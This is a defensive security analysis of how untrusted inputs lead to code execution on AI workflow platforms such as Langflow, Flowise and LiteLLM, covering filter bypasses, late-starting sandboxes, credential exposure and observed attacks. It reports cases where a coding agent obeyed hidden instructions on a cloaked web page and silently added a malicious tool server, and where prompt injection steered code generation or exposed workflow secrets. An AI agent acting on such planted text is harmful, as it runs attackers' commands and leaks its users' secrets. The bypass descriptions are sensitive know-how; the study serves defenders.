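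Firewalls offered little protection because the request came from the user's own browser. Even a Langflow server that accepted connections only from inside a company was exposed whenever an employee with an active session visited a malicious page. The employee's role made little difference unless the deployer had installed Langflow's authorisation plugin.

Version 1.6.0, released in September 2025, let deployers choose which sites to accept but kept the unsafe default. Obsidian thinks the Langflow team was reluctant to tighten it because some deployers run the web interface and the server on different sites, and stricter cookies might have broken those installations. The team planned safer defaults for version 1.7.

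### Inputs that steer a model

In each case so far, the attacker depended on a mistake in how a program handled requests, files or sessions. When a language model processes the input, ordinary text can be enough to influence configuration.

The coding agent Windsurf could read web pages and edit its own list of MCP tool servers. OX Security demonstrated CVE-2026-30615 with a website that offered a useful-looking prompt for visitors to copy into Windsurf. When Windsurf requested the page, the site returned different content that included an instruction for the agent. The agent followed it and added a stdio tool server to the list without showing the user the change. Windsurf immediately started the server, running the attacker's command on the user's machine.

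The user could have read the page carefully in a browser and found nothing wrong, because the instruction appeared only in the copy Windsurf received. A person who inspects a source may therefore not see what the model will read there.

Langflow's Smart Transform node asks a model for a one-line Python function and runs it without passing it through a configuration file. According to VulDB's *langflow-ai Langflow Desktop 1.8.3 Execution with Unnecessary Privileges*, Langflow inserted the user's input directly into the prompt that asked for the function. If the shop's employee uses this node to clean up what customers type, such as order numbers with stray spaces, a customer could type a request for a different function, and the model might write that one instead.

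Published severity ratings for this flaw differ widely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7700* (2026) lists 2.1 on the newer version of the CVSS scale and 6.3 on the older one, while Kennedy gives 8.8. The most likely reason is that the ratings assume different levels of damage. With the other values equal, the older formula gives 6.3 for limited damage and 8.8 for severe damage. The higher score seems more accurate, since the code runs on the host without a sandbox. INCIBE also lists Langflow only up to 1.8.4 as affected, but Kennedy says the fix arrived in 1.10.3 and 1.11.0. The versions in between are probably vulnerable too, and a scanner that relied on the official record would miss them.

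OSV's *PYSEC-2026-376* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Langflow's CSV Agent, whose developers had permanently enabled a tool that lets the model run Python.

Steering a model is less reliable than sending code to an open route, though an attacker whose first message fails can usually try different wording. Steering is also harder to detect, because an instruction to a model can look like any other sentence in the document around it. A link inside an archive or a flow definition inside a chat request is unusual enough for a program to flag.

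### How far "configuration" reaches

Obsidian's principle concerns input that can influence configuration. A strict reader might accept the requests to Letta and Langflow as examples but object to several of the others. The archive containing the link didn't change any settings. Smart Transform ran a function that nobody had saved, in a node whose settings stayed the same.

Windsurf raises no such difficulty, since the agent edited a configuration file. For Smart Transform, the objection assumes that configuration must be stored, but some inputs carry configuration that the platform never stores. Langflow used the flow definition from a public chat request once without saving it, and a tweak also lasts for only one run. The definition has the same contents as a saved flow and does the same job. It counts as configuration because it determines what the platform runs. A function written by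 a model also determines what the platform runs, so it counts as configuration too.

On this reading, the principle would be better worded without "configuration", referring simply to input that can influence what runs. Obsidian's own rule of thumb for stdio MCP mentions only influence over which process starts. The principle probably uses the word "configuration" because it grew out of a case about tool-server settings. Under either wording, an input still has to be able to supply or change the command or code.

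In the stolen-password case, configuration in the ordinary sense does eventually change, when the intruder logs in and builds a flow, but it is debatable whether the archive influenced it or only the intruder did. The archive leaked a password, and a person then misused it. Because the login page worked correctly when it accepted the right password, a defender could have stopped the attack only before the login, by refusing links in archives, keeping the password where the parser couldn't read it, or not letting outsiders upload documents. A threat model that left out the archive would miss all of these defenses.

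Here "influence" needs the wider reading, which includes effects that pass through the attacker. Denning's transitivity supports this, because information moves from the server to the attacker and a command then moves from the attacker to the server. The first movement is a loss of secrecy and the second a loss of integrity, and people often review the two separately. Someone who traces only what the archive can write will stop at the vector database and conclude that the archive is harmless.

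This reading needs a limit, since a fraudulent email that tricks an administrator into revealing the password would also influence configuration. Such emails belong in an organisation's threat model, but it already covers them under stolen passwords. The principle is most useful for inputs that make the platform itself release something, such as credentials. The hostile web page in the Langflow case is one such input, because Langflow received the page's request and issued the tokens.

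The narrow reading would also be a poor guide to published advisories. These often assign a flaw to a class in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The classes describe the programming error, so flaws that all let an outsider decide what runs end up under different headings:

| Flaw | How the input gains influence | Weakness class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
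| Flowise `overrideConfig` | Carries configuration | External control of a configuration setting | GitLab |
| Langflow public chat route | Carries configuration | Code injection | vuln.today |
| Langflow archive upload | Gains the right to configure | Path traversal | IBM |
| Langflow profile pictures | Gains the right to configure | Path traversal | CrowdSec |
| Langflow Smart Transform | Steers a model | Injection | INCIBE |

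Path traversal means getting a program to open a file outside the folder it should stay in. A defender searching these records for configuration weaknesses would find the Flowise flaw but none of the four Langflow flaws.

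## Which boundaries stop an input, and why filters often fail

An outsider's text may influence what the platform runs and still do no harm, provided a boundary lies between that text and the running code. The third premise of the argument is then false. There are three kinds of boundary, and each has its own conditions:

- An authorisation check refuses a request unless the person behind it may run code. It has to cover every route to the code-execution path, and people must not be able to give themselves the role it asks for.
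- Isolation lets the code run but withholds the server's privileges, files and credentials. The restrictions have to be in force before the first line of supplied code runs.
- Informed approval holds the code back until someone whom the operators trust to run it has seen what will run and agreed.

A filter still lets the same people send code to the same process, as long as the code doesn't look like anything the filter rejects. Flowise relied mainly on filters and kept repairing them until the project ended.

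### The CSV Agent

Flowise's CSV Agent answered questions about a data file by having a language model write a line or two of Python for pandas, a library for working with tables. Flowise then ran that code on the server. In the prompt, Flowise instructed the model to use only table operations and warned that the code would be checked. Flowise checked it against a list of forbidden patterns, such as the names of functions that open files or start programs.

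In version 3.0.13, one pattern was supposed to reject any import except the libraries pandas and numpy. It checked only the first library named after "import", but Python allows several on one line. Anyone who could chat with such a flow might therefore get the model to write a line that passed the check and gave access to the operating system. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), based on a report from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, scores the flaw 9.8 and classifies it as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

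Version 3.1.0 closed that gap. In 3.1.2 the list had 38 patterns and forbade all imports, since Flowise loaded pandas and numpy in advance. Kennedy tried seven inputs against it, and six got through. The filter blocked only the control, a plain import of a forbidden library. One successful input wrote the forbidden names as character codes, which became names only when the program ran, after the filter had finished.

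The node also had a field where an editor could write the instruction for reading the file, and Flowise checked this against the same list. Jahnke and colleagues got past the check without importing anything, by using a pandas function that loads saved Python objects. Loading such an object can run code. Claude pointed them to another way through pandas, which keeps a reference to one of the forbidden libraries inside its own modules.

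Flowise's first patch for this added the loading function to the list. It also required the text to begin with the name of the usual file-reading function and to contain no line breaks or semicolons. The researchers bypassed these checks by putting their code inside that function's brackets. A further patch permitted only the one function call. Other people found the same weakness in those months. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent customReadCSV Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records that Flowise received one report about the field on 24 February, and a second advisory from Zero Day Initiative records another on 22 April.

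The last problem was Unicode normalisation. Python converts some unusual characters in names to ordinary letters before it runs a program, so a filter and Python can interpret the same name differently. Flowise stopped relying on filtering and deleted the CSV Agent and a similar Airtable node in version 3.1.3.

That version also closed a hole that the filters had never covered. Flowise pasted the data file into the Python program as a string of encoded text. The code listing from Jahnke's team shows that Flowise encoded the file itself only if the file was in its own storage. If the node's setting contained the file, Flowise treated it as already encoded and pasted it in unchanged. The team had ruled out an attack here on the grounds that Flowise encoded the file first, and encoded text can't contain the quotation mark that would end the string. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-69264* (2026),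 neither of the node's two validators examined this part of the program. An editor could plant code there, and it would run when anyone sent the flow a message.

### The tool-server settings

The filter on Flowise's tool servers went through a similar series of repairs. GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025) had explained that the Custom MCP feature was meant to run operating-system commands, and that Flowise had no role-based access control to limit who used it. Flowise's defence was a check, on by default, that allowed only the commands `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` and `docker`. It also rejected suspicious file paths, characters with a special meaning to the command line, and changes to three environment variables.

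The list permits only five commands, but all five exist to run other programs. For example, `npx` can download and run a JavaScript package from a public registry, a code repository or a web address, so an attacker only had to publish one. Obsidian Security reported this and recommended isolating the tool servers or turning stdio off by default. OX Security reported a related bypass.

Flowise blocked the command options that made these attacks work, but its new blocklist also had gaps. According to Rapid7, a security vendor, the list before version 3.1.2 blocked the short spelling of one option but not the long one, and omitted a Docker subcommand that can also execute commands.

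Programs take settings from environment variables as well as from their options, and the filter's checks on those variables also had gaps. CVE-2026-41268, which Jeremy Brown discovered, combined one of these gaps with a mistake in how Flowise checked permission for overrides, the settings that a caller may send with a chat message. Flowise skipped the permission check for uploaded files, which it recognised by a marker in the text, but it accepted that marker anywhere in the value of any setting. An outsider could therefore replace a tool server's configuration. The filter still limited the command, but it didn't block a variable that makes Node.js load extra code at startup.

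Flowise's advisory lists three conditions for the attack: the flow is public, it contains an MCP tool node, and someone has turned overrides on. The advisory's demonstration uses the flow's identifier, so its claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the installation is an exaggeration. NVD's *CVE-2026-41268 Detail* (2026) lists 3.1.0 as the fixed version.

Part of the fix was to add the variable to the list of forbidden ones, which then had four entries. Researchers soon found more ways around it:

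- `npx` reads its options from environment variables too, and one of these had the same effect as an option that Flowise had blocked. This was the gap that Obsidian's test file used, and INCIBE lists it as CVE-2026-69263.
- Windows ignores capitalisation in the names of environment variables, but the filter didn't. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-58057* (2026), a forbidden name in different capitals passed the check and still worked.
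- Python has variables that in combination make it start another program. Rapid7 lists this one as CVE-2026-73601.

Flowise finally replaced the denylist with a list of permitted variables. It also changed the default connection type so that the node would accept only tool servers reached over the web unless a deployer chose stdio. Jahnke and colleagues consider the new default a sufficient fix. But on a server where the deployer had chosen stdio, they got past the new list too, without using any environment variable. The check on arguments rejected absolute file paths, which start at the top of the file system. But the official Docker image started tool servers there, so a relative path could lead to any file, including a script that an editor had uploaded as a document.

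### Harmful requests that are also valid

Many of these gaps arose because the filter interpreted a piece of text differently than Python, `npx` or Windows did. A more careful developer could have closed each of them, though probably not all of them in advance.

Obsidian's objection would apply even to a filter without such mistakes. When a feature exists to run code, a harmful request can have exactly the same form as a legitimate one. For example, `npx` followed by a package name is a normal way to start a tool server. Whether the package is safe depends on who wrote it and what it does, and the configuration doesn't include that information. For this reason, Obsidian's researchers expected patches and bypasses to continue indefinitely, so they didn't report the `npx` variable to Flowise.

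In the discussion of the patch that blocked options, Obsidian argued for treating stdio as unsafe and making deployers opt in. The Flowise team answered that they wanted to "limit what we know is bad" without removing features that people might depend on. Obsidian calls this trade-off understandable, and I agree, because a new default would have disabled working tool servers upon upgrade, and the filter closed many of the obvious routes.

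Even so, the reply is weaker than it sounds. An opt-in would have kept the feature available to anyone willing to change one setting. Obsidian notes that the filter, by blocking the options, also disrupted part of what the feature was for. And because Flowise is open source, attackers can read the list of "what we know is bad".

### When a strict allowlist works

An allowlist is enough if every value it accepts is safe, whoever chose it. Flowise had one allowlist that met this standard and one that didn't, both in a node that lets one flow call another. The node built a short JavaScript program containing the other flow's identifier and the server's address. The identifier had to be a UUID, a fixed pattern of hexadecimal digits and hyphens that cannot contain code. The address only had to be a valid URL, which can end with a # followed by almost any text, and Jahnke's team put their code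 there. Flowise could have avoided the problem by passing the address to the program as a separate value, as it did with the customer's message.

For tool servers, each permitted value has to specify the command, its arguments, its environment variables and the exact version of the package. The version matters because a publisher can replace a harmless package with a harmful one under the same name. An administrator at the shop would store these details in an entry called "warehouse tool", and a flow editor would pick it from a menu, sending only the entry's name in the request. Obsidian recommends something close to this, limiting execution to packages approved in advance.

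Such a list works because an administrator has decided beforehand which tools to authorise. The drawback is that nobody can add a tool without asking, which would hardly matter to an organisation with three tools but would matter to people who use the platform to experiment.

### LiteLLM reserves the feature for administrators

The LiteLLM gateway also let users add stdio tool servers and passed their commands to the operating system unchecked (CVE-2026-30623). In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) list four changes that their company made. LiteLLM now permits only seven commands. It rejects any other command when a request arrives, and it checks again when it starts a tool server, so entries from before the upgrade are checked too. Two preview routes now require the PROXY_ADMIN role.

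The seven commands are Flowise's five plus `uvx` and `deno`, which also run other people's programs. The list therefore adds little protection, and most of it comes from the role. Checking any rule again at launch is a good idea, because a configuration can reach the server through an old database row or a file as well as through the form.

The two preview routes let a user try out a tool server before saving it. Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026) says their new role requirement brings them into line with the route for saving, which evidently had one already. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), a separate record for the preview routes, explains that they had accepted any valid key, although a preview started the command just as a real launch would. The developers had restricted who could add a tool server but not who could try one. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that attackers had exploited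 this flaw and that CISA had added it to its catalogue.

Restricting a feature to administrators helps only if ordinary users can't become administrators. In LiteLLM they could, because when a user created an API key, LiteLLM stored the list of routes the key could open without checking it against the user's own permissions (NVD, 2026). An ordinary user could therefore create a key that opened administrator routes, then call one of those routes to promote their own account to `proxy_admin`, as Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes. LiteLLM finished fixing this in version 1.83.14. Version 1.83.7 had the new role check on the preview routes, but any ordinary user could still obtain the role.

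The Hacker News advises deployers to re-check every account that holds `proxy_admin` and to treat the role as access to the host machine. It is right to treat the role this way, because an administrator can still start any program through the permitted commands. The role check won't stop a hostile configuration that an administrator brings in from outside, as with a Flowise import.

### Sandboxes that started too late

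Isolation can still help in that case because it restricts code regardless of who supplied it, but how well it works depends heavily on how the developers set it up.

Flowise's function node ran JavaScript that users wrote. Deployers with a key for E2B, an outside sandbox service, could run the code there. Without a key, and for some features even with one, Flowise used its own copy of vm2, a library that runs untrusted JavaScript inside the server's own process. vm2 wraps the objects that pass between the untrusted code and the server, and tries to intercept anything dangerous. Its maintainers at one point abandoned the project and warned against using it in production.

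Flowise also let the sandboxed code use a few outside libraries, whose internal functions had no such wrapper. An earlier escape had gone through two libraries for controlling a browser, so Flowise cut the default list to three. One of the three was moment, which formats dates and loads a small file for each language. To check that a language name isn't a file path, moment calls a function that belongs to the name itself. Jahnke and colleagues supplied a fake name whose function always passed the check. The library then loaded a script they had uploaded earlier, which ran outside the sandbox.

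The Flowise team at first blamed their outdated copy of vm2. After a second report, they removed the moment library from the list and kept vm2. The researchers found no escape through the two remaining libraries, but they still advise against vm2. They had recommended isolated-vm, which vm2's maintainers also suggest as the replacement.

Activepieces used that stronger kind of sandbox, an isolate, which is a separate compartment of the JavaScript engine. Kennedy found that Activepieces loaded users' modules in the main process first. Loading a JavaScript module executes its top-level code, so a hostile module's code ran before the isolate was involved. Dify's preload has the same problem because it runs just before the single call that applies all the sandbox's protections. That call restricts the program's view of the file system, limits the requests it can make to the operating system,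 and switches from root to an unprivileged user. In Kennedy's test, the preload could read the file where Linux stores password hashes.

Kennedy concludes that the sandboxes in the study failed because something ran before them, something leaked into them, or nobody had switched them on, not because they were weak. Flowise's CSV Agent, for example, ran Python in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript engine, but Flowise left open Pyodide's default bridge to the server's JavaScript.

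The conclusion doesn't extend to every platform. Flowise's copy of vm2 had a published escape that worked on version 3.1.1 without using moment. LiteLLM had written its own sandbox for guardrails, which are checks on traffic through the gateway, and researchers escaped from it by rewriting the compiled code while it ran. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026) records that LiteLLM replaced this sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing library, in version 1.83.11. Defenders have to check both whether the sandbox is sound and what surrounds it.

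From these failures it is possible to say what an effective sandbox must exclude:

- supplied code that runs before the restrictions apply, including imports, validation steps and setup scripts;
- objects, libraries and bridges that belong to the server's process, which a separate process or container rules out most simply;
- root privileges;
- the server's files, especially folders from which the server or another program later loads code;
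- the server's environment variables and credentials, and network access that the task doesn't need.

A sandbox is a reliable boundary only if the person who supplies the code can't control its settings. Flowise permitted `docker` as a command, so whoever wrote a tool server's configuration could run the server in a container and also choose the container's options. Those options determine which of the host's files the container can open.

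A defender can test much of this by running a harmless script inside the sandbox. The script should report that it runs as an unprivileged user, finds no secrets in the environment variables, and cannot connect to the order database.

### What a person has to see before approving

Flowise did not ask for approval when a user imported a stranger's flow. If it had shown a box with the words "This flow contains a custom tool. Continue?", an employee who clicked "yes" would have agreed to the flow without learning that it named a command. For her consent to count, the box would have to show the whole command, including its arguments and environment variables, and explain that it will run on the company's server, not in her browser. The company would also have to trust her to run commands there.

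A platform has to ask for the user's approval before it previews a tool server. Flowise started the server to list its tools, and LiteLLM's preview routes did the same. Anyone who used either preview to check whether a server was safe would already have run it.

Showing a user the complete configuration may not be enough for her to judge whether it is safe. The configuration in Obsidian's test file contained a permitted command, a link and one obscure variable, and the harmful code was at the linked web address. To approve it sensibly, she would need to know who controls the address and what is there. Her approval would also have to apply to a fixed version of the code, or the owner could change it afterward.

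Coding agents test this standard well because they rely on approval more than the platforms do. When a user marks a project as trusted in Claude Code, hooks in the project's files may run commands. That one approval covers a folder that might hold hundreds of files, and the user may not have read any of the commands, so approving the project falls well short of seeing what will run.

Obsidian nevertheless accepts a yes to the trust prompt as consent, and there are decent reasons to agree. The machine belongs to the user, the prompt appears before the hooks run, and people accept the same kind of risk whenever they install a program. The argument is much weaker for someone who opened the project only to read it and thought the prompt was a formality. The prompt would serve that person better if it listed the project's commands. Asking again whenever the commands changed would also help, since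 a colleague's update can add a hook to a project the user trusted months ago.

User approval works better for changes to an agent's list of tool servers, because a single entry is short enough to show in full. Obsidian and OX disagree about whether a user's approval of such a change is a boundary. That depends on whether the approval prompt shows the command or only the name of the file that the agent wants to change.

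### Turning the feature off

If a deployer doesn't need a code-execution path, turning it off is simpler than guarding it. Flowise Cloud ran without stdio MCP, so the gaps in the tool-server filter didn't matter there.

Although the 2025 advisory that Corgea reproduces had suggested a similar default, Flowise introduced one for self-hosted installations only much later, with the patch for the Python variables flaw. The record of that flaw lists versions before 3.1.3 as affected, so 3.1.3 is probably the first release with the safer default.

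Turning stdio off breaks tool servers that need the platform's own files, and the others have to run on another machine, where someone has to start and maintain them. In return, the person who runs that machine chooses the command, and a flow file can supply only an address.

Upgrading may not turn off stdio. If a deployer set `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL=stdio` by hand, that setting overrides the new default, and the server will keep starting whatever commands its flows specify until someone removes the line.

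## What running code can reach: databases, APIs and cloud accounts

If no boundary stops an input, the harm depends on what the resulting code can reach. Unless it is sandboxed, the code runs as the platform's own process or a child of it, so the operating system lets it do whatever the platform may do. On the shop's server, the platform can do much more than answer questions about kettles.

### What the code inherits

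A child process receives a copy of its parent's environment variables unless the parent removes them, and deployers use these variables to give platforms some of their most valuable secrets. Flowise could take its database password from an environment variable, according to Mintlify's *environment variables*, a copy of the Flowise documentation. Flowise's own *environment variables* also lists a variable for the cloud file storage access key.

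The code can also open any file that the platform's account can read, including those in folders the deployer has mounted (made available inside the container). The riskiest thing to mount is probably the Docker socket, which programs use to control the software that runs the containers. A platform that starts its tasks in containers may need the socket, but any code that can use it can inspect the other containers on the machine and can usually start new ones with access to the host's files.

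An intruder who runs code on the chatbot's server also gets that server's network access. A firewall that blocks outsiders from the order database has to let the server through, and it can't distinguish the chatbot's queries from the intruder's.

A rented cloud machine may also have a role, a set of permissions in the company's cloud account that the deployer attaches to the machine. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for the role from a service at a fixed internal address. This is an improvement because nobody has to store a password, but someone who searches the server for secrets won't find these credentials, and code running there can request them just as the platform does. If the role allows reading every storage bucket in the account, the code can read them all.

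Access to these systems tends to be concentrated in one place. The security vendor Wiz points out in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that a LiteLLM gateway can hold a key for every model provider it uses, run with cloud permissions and connect to internal services through MCP tool servers.

### Why encrypting stored credentials doesn't help

Flowise let editors save an API key once and reuse it in many nodes. Flowise's *v1.3.0 migration guide*, which describes an early version, says Flowise encrypted the keys before storing them in its database and never sent decrypted keys back to the browser. This protects the keys from a colleague who looks through a node's settings and from a thief who gets only a copy of the database.

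Encrypting stored keys doesn't protect them from code on the server. The server has to send the model provider the real key whenever a customer asks a question, so it must be able to decrypt the key without anyone typing a password. Code running with the server's privileges can decrypt it too.

The sample settings in the guide put the database and the encryption key in the same directory, so a backup of that directory would contain both. The documentation that Mintlify reproduces lists AWS Secrets Manager, a separate storage service, as another place for the key. Storing the key there keeps it out of the backup, but the server still has to fetch it, and an intruder's code can fetch it the same way.

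An intruder who can change an application's code may be able to steal keys without decrypting them. Microsoft (2026), which sells security products, investigated a break-in at an installation of RAGFlow, a platform for answering questions from documents. The intruders changed the program to send them a copy of any model provider's key when someone entered it, so the way RAGFlow stored the key afterwards did not protect it.

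Keeping a secret only in memory is not much safer. Wiz saw attackers try to get LiteLLM's master key from the program's Python modules, because no file contained it. The command Wiz published starts a new Python process, which wouldn't share the gateway's memory, so this attempt may have failed. But code that runs inside the platform's process, such as Langflow's custom components, could read the secret directly.

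### Airflow 3 and the database password

The better remedy is to run users' code in a process that never receives the secrets. Airflow 3 does this properly in only one of the three components that run authors' code.

Airflow keeps its records in a metadata database, including its Dags, their past runs and the stored connections to other systems. Workers normally have no password for this database. A task that needs data from it sends a request to the API server through the Execution API, using a short-lived signed token to authenticate. Apache Airflow says that workers "genuinely cannot access the metadata database directly". That isn't true if the deployer has given them the password, for example by copying one configuration file to every machine.

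The other two components are the Dag File Processor, which reads authors' files to find the tasks they define, and the Triggerer, which waits for events so that workers don't have to. Both run authors' code in a child process whose parent has the database password. The Dag File Processor removes the database details before it starts the child, so that authors don't use the database by accident.

A Dag author can still get the database password, because the parent and child processes run as the same Unix user. By default, Linux lets a process read the environment variables of another process that belongs to the same user. The child can also open the parent's configuration files or rerun any command the parent used to fetch its secrets. With the password, the author can read and change anything in the database, including other teams' Dags and connections. If the parent's environment also contains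 the key that signs the tokens, the author can forge a token for any task.

The table shows which secrets each component needs in a well-hardened installation.

| Component | Runs authors' code? | Database password | Token-signing key | Key to stored connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduler | Only with the Local Executor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dag File Processor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
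| Triggerer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worker | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The worker's last entry, the key that decrypts stored connections, is less of a risk than it looks, because a worker without the database has nothing to decrypt. The worker doesn't need the key anyway, since the API server sends it connections ready for use. The token doesn't restrict a task to its own Dag's connections, so code on a worker can request any of them, and can start or clear other Dags' runs. Removing the database password from workers therefore protects Airflow's own records much better than it protects the outside systems Airflow connects to.

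It also does little against a malicious author, since Airflow reads every author's file in the Dag File Processor, where code in the file can get the database password. It protects better against people who aren't authors. In the sales report example, whoever starts the job can inject a shell command, but the command runs on a worker, where the database password isn't available. If the command obtained the task's token, it could still retrieve the connections.

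Apache Airflow's developers document all this as a design choice, not a vulnerability, but they plan to change it. In the shorter term, they want to run the child processes as a separate user with few privileges. Later, both components would go through the API server, as workers do, and would not need the password. Until then, deployers who don't want their authors to have access to the database have to set up the separate user themselves. They can then also block the child processes' network access to the database.

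### A connection is also an input

Running code can reach the shop's order database, and the delivery notes in it are lower-trust inputs whenever the model reads them. The same is true of replies in the ticket system, because someone outside the shop may answer a ticket the chatbot opens. Even the model provider's answers are inputs, as Jahnke's team showed by pointing a Flowise node at their own model server.

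Anthropic offers a GitHub Action that runs Claude Code inside a project's automated workflows. In June 2026, Microsoft found that untrusted text from GitHub, such as an issue, could lead the agent to expose the workflow's secrets (Microsoft, 2026). The same product took in text from strangers and had access to secrets an attacker would want.

An intruder whose code can write to the order database could also leave an instruction for the chatbot in a delivery note. The chatbot might read it weeks later, after the defenders had fixed the original flaw. If the code connected to the database through an account that can only read orders, this would not be possible.

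The most sensitive connection of this kind is to the platform's own database. Platforms store flows and tool-server settings there, so anyone who can write to it may be able to change what the platform runs without logging in. Suppose the shop keeps its orders on the same database server as its flows and tool-server settings, and the chatbot's database node, which only needs to look up orders, uses an account that can write to all of them. A customer who could steer the node's queries could then reach the tool-server settings.

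### What attackers did on Langflow servers

Much of the evidence about attacks comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack. Honeypots show what attackers try and how quickly, but not how many companies have been harmed.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), from another security vendor, tracks attacks on the flaw in Langflow's public chatbots. The advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and the first attempt on a decoy came just under 20 hours later. Nobody had published a working attack, but the advisory gave enough detail to build one, since it named the vulnerable route and explained how code got in. Attack requests came from six IP addresses in the first two days. Four probably belonged to one operator, whose scanner only checked whether the attack worked. The most thorough attacker copied the server's environment variables about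 25 hours after the advisory, then searched for databases and read settings files, which often hold passwords.

According to Sysdig, organisations typically take about 20 days to install a patch. In this case, even a very fast organisation would have had trouble, because the release Langflow announced as the fix was still vulnerable.

*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, describes two intruders on the company's decoys. One decoy ran Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login and went online on 12 May 2026. Eight days later an intruder had a command line on it, and on 30 May the intruder ran a program that collected credentials for 20 seconds and sent them away. The other intruder got in on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow had fixed more than a year earlier. That intruder mined cryptocurrency, turned off the machine's audit log and began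 scanning for more victims.

In the attacks on CVE-2026-0768 that began on 30 August, attackers looked for OpenAI and AWS keys in the environment variables and for the file with Langflow's signing key, according to VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). They also checked the size of the server's command history, perhaps to tell a machine that people use from a decoy.

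By late October 2026, six Langflow flaws were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The table compares CISA's dates with the dates when VulnCheck listed the same flaws as exploited, as Reiter and colleagues report them.

| Flaw | VulnCheck's list | CISA's catalogue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
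| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from the comparison. But a defender who waited for CISA to list CVE-2026-0770 would have left it unaddressed for five months. VulnCheck's list also included six other Langflow flaws that were missing from CISA's, including the profile-picture flaw (CVE-2026-33497). CVE-2026-0768 was also missing from CISA's catalogue two months after attacks on it began.

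IBM rates the severity of two newer Langflow flaws at 9.8, and attackers can exploit both without an account. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixed them. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already had a module for one of them, but the module only lists a server's tools and doesn't run code.

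### From one process to the rest of the company

The break-ins that Microsoft investigated show how intruders get from the platform to other systems. In the LiteLLM case, they probably started with the preview routes for tool servers. These routes normally require a valid key, but a flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, could remove that requirement. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a post-authentication flaw without logging in if another component is also flawed.

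The intruders' code read the gateway's environment variables, which contained the model providers' keys, LiteLLM's master key and the address and password of its database. The code then used that password to log in to the database, which ran on a separate Azure service, without exploiting any flaw in the database. It copied the model settings and the keys that LiteLLM had issued to its users. The intruders also prepared the host to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves ways to return.

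In the Kestra case, intruders probably bypassed the login and then created a workflow, which gave them a shell. The deployer had mounted the Docker socket, so the intruders could list the other containers on the machine and read their environment variables. This exposed any password in those variables, even if it belonged to a program that had no flaw and no connection to Kestra.

### Counting exposed servers

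Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attacks on VulnCheck's decoys through three of the Langflow flaws. One attacker can break into the same decoy many times, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of attackers, and it doesn't measure the number of victims at all.

VulnCheck's internet scan found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers online. OX Security's earlier search found a similar number, more than 915, exposed to the internet, although an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable. Sysdig infers a "massive attack surface" from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, which are much weaker evidence of how many servers are at risk because people can star a project without running it on a server.

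OX Security's figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is an extrapolation, so a defender shouldn't compare it directly with VulnCheck's hundreds, which were counted. OX counted about 7,000 publicly accessible servers across all the products it studied. Most of the difference would have to be copies that a scan can't find, on laptops and inside company networks. Some of those are at risk, since a hostile web page could reach an internal Langflow server through an employee's browser.

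The number of servers is also a poor guide to the harm, because one gateway may hold the keys for a whole company.

### Reducing the reach

Even if an intruder can still run code on the platform, the deployer can limit what that code can do. The simplest way is to give the platform narrower credentials. The shop's chatbot only needs to look up orders, so its database account doesn't need permission to change them or to read the payroll. Microsoft recommends limiting LiteLLM's own database account in the same way. It also recommends giving each team its own LiteLLM key with a spending limit, instead of sharing the master key. Separate keys help if one team's application leaks its key, but they help much less if intruders take over the gateway, which still has to hold the providers' keys for every team.

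Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) described attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for application secrets and then used them inside the organisations they belonged to. A token that had expired an hour after it leaked would have been useless to them. Expiry matters particularly in Airflow, because the Apache Airflow project acknowledges that its workers' tokens can't be revoked. Expiry doesn't stop an intruder who is still on the server and can keep using each new token as it arrives, or someone who has stolen the signing key and can make new tokens.

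Limiting outbound traffic makes it harder for attackers to send out stolen data, download more programs or contact a mining service. Microsoft advises blocking all outgoing connections except those to the model providers and other services the platform needs. The block has to be on the network. The intruders' program on the LiteLLM server tried three tools in turn to send out what it had found, so removing one of them from the machine would not have stopped it. Attackers can also hide data in the domain names a server looks up, so Microsoft recommends filtering and logging those lookups too.

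Blocking outbound connections can't stop data from leaving in the platform's own replies. In the archive attack on Langflow, the chatbot included the stolen file's contents in its reply to the person who asked for it. The Kestra intruders saved some of the data they collected in Kestra's own key-value store, where they could presumably have read it through the normal interface.

After a break-in, a server needs a clean installation before it gets new keys. The RAGFlow intruders had changed a file that the program loads each time it starts, so they could keep copying new keys even after a restart. An administrator who replaced the stolen keys before reinstalling would have entered the new ones into the altered program.

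## How to inventory the inputs, with a worked example

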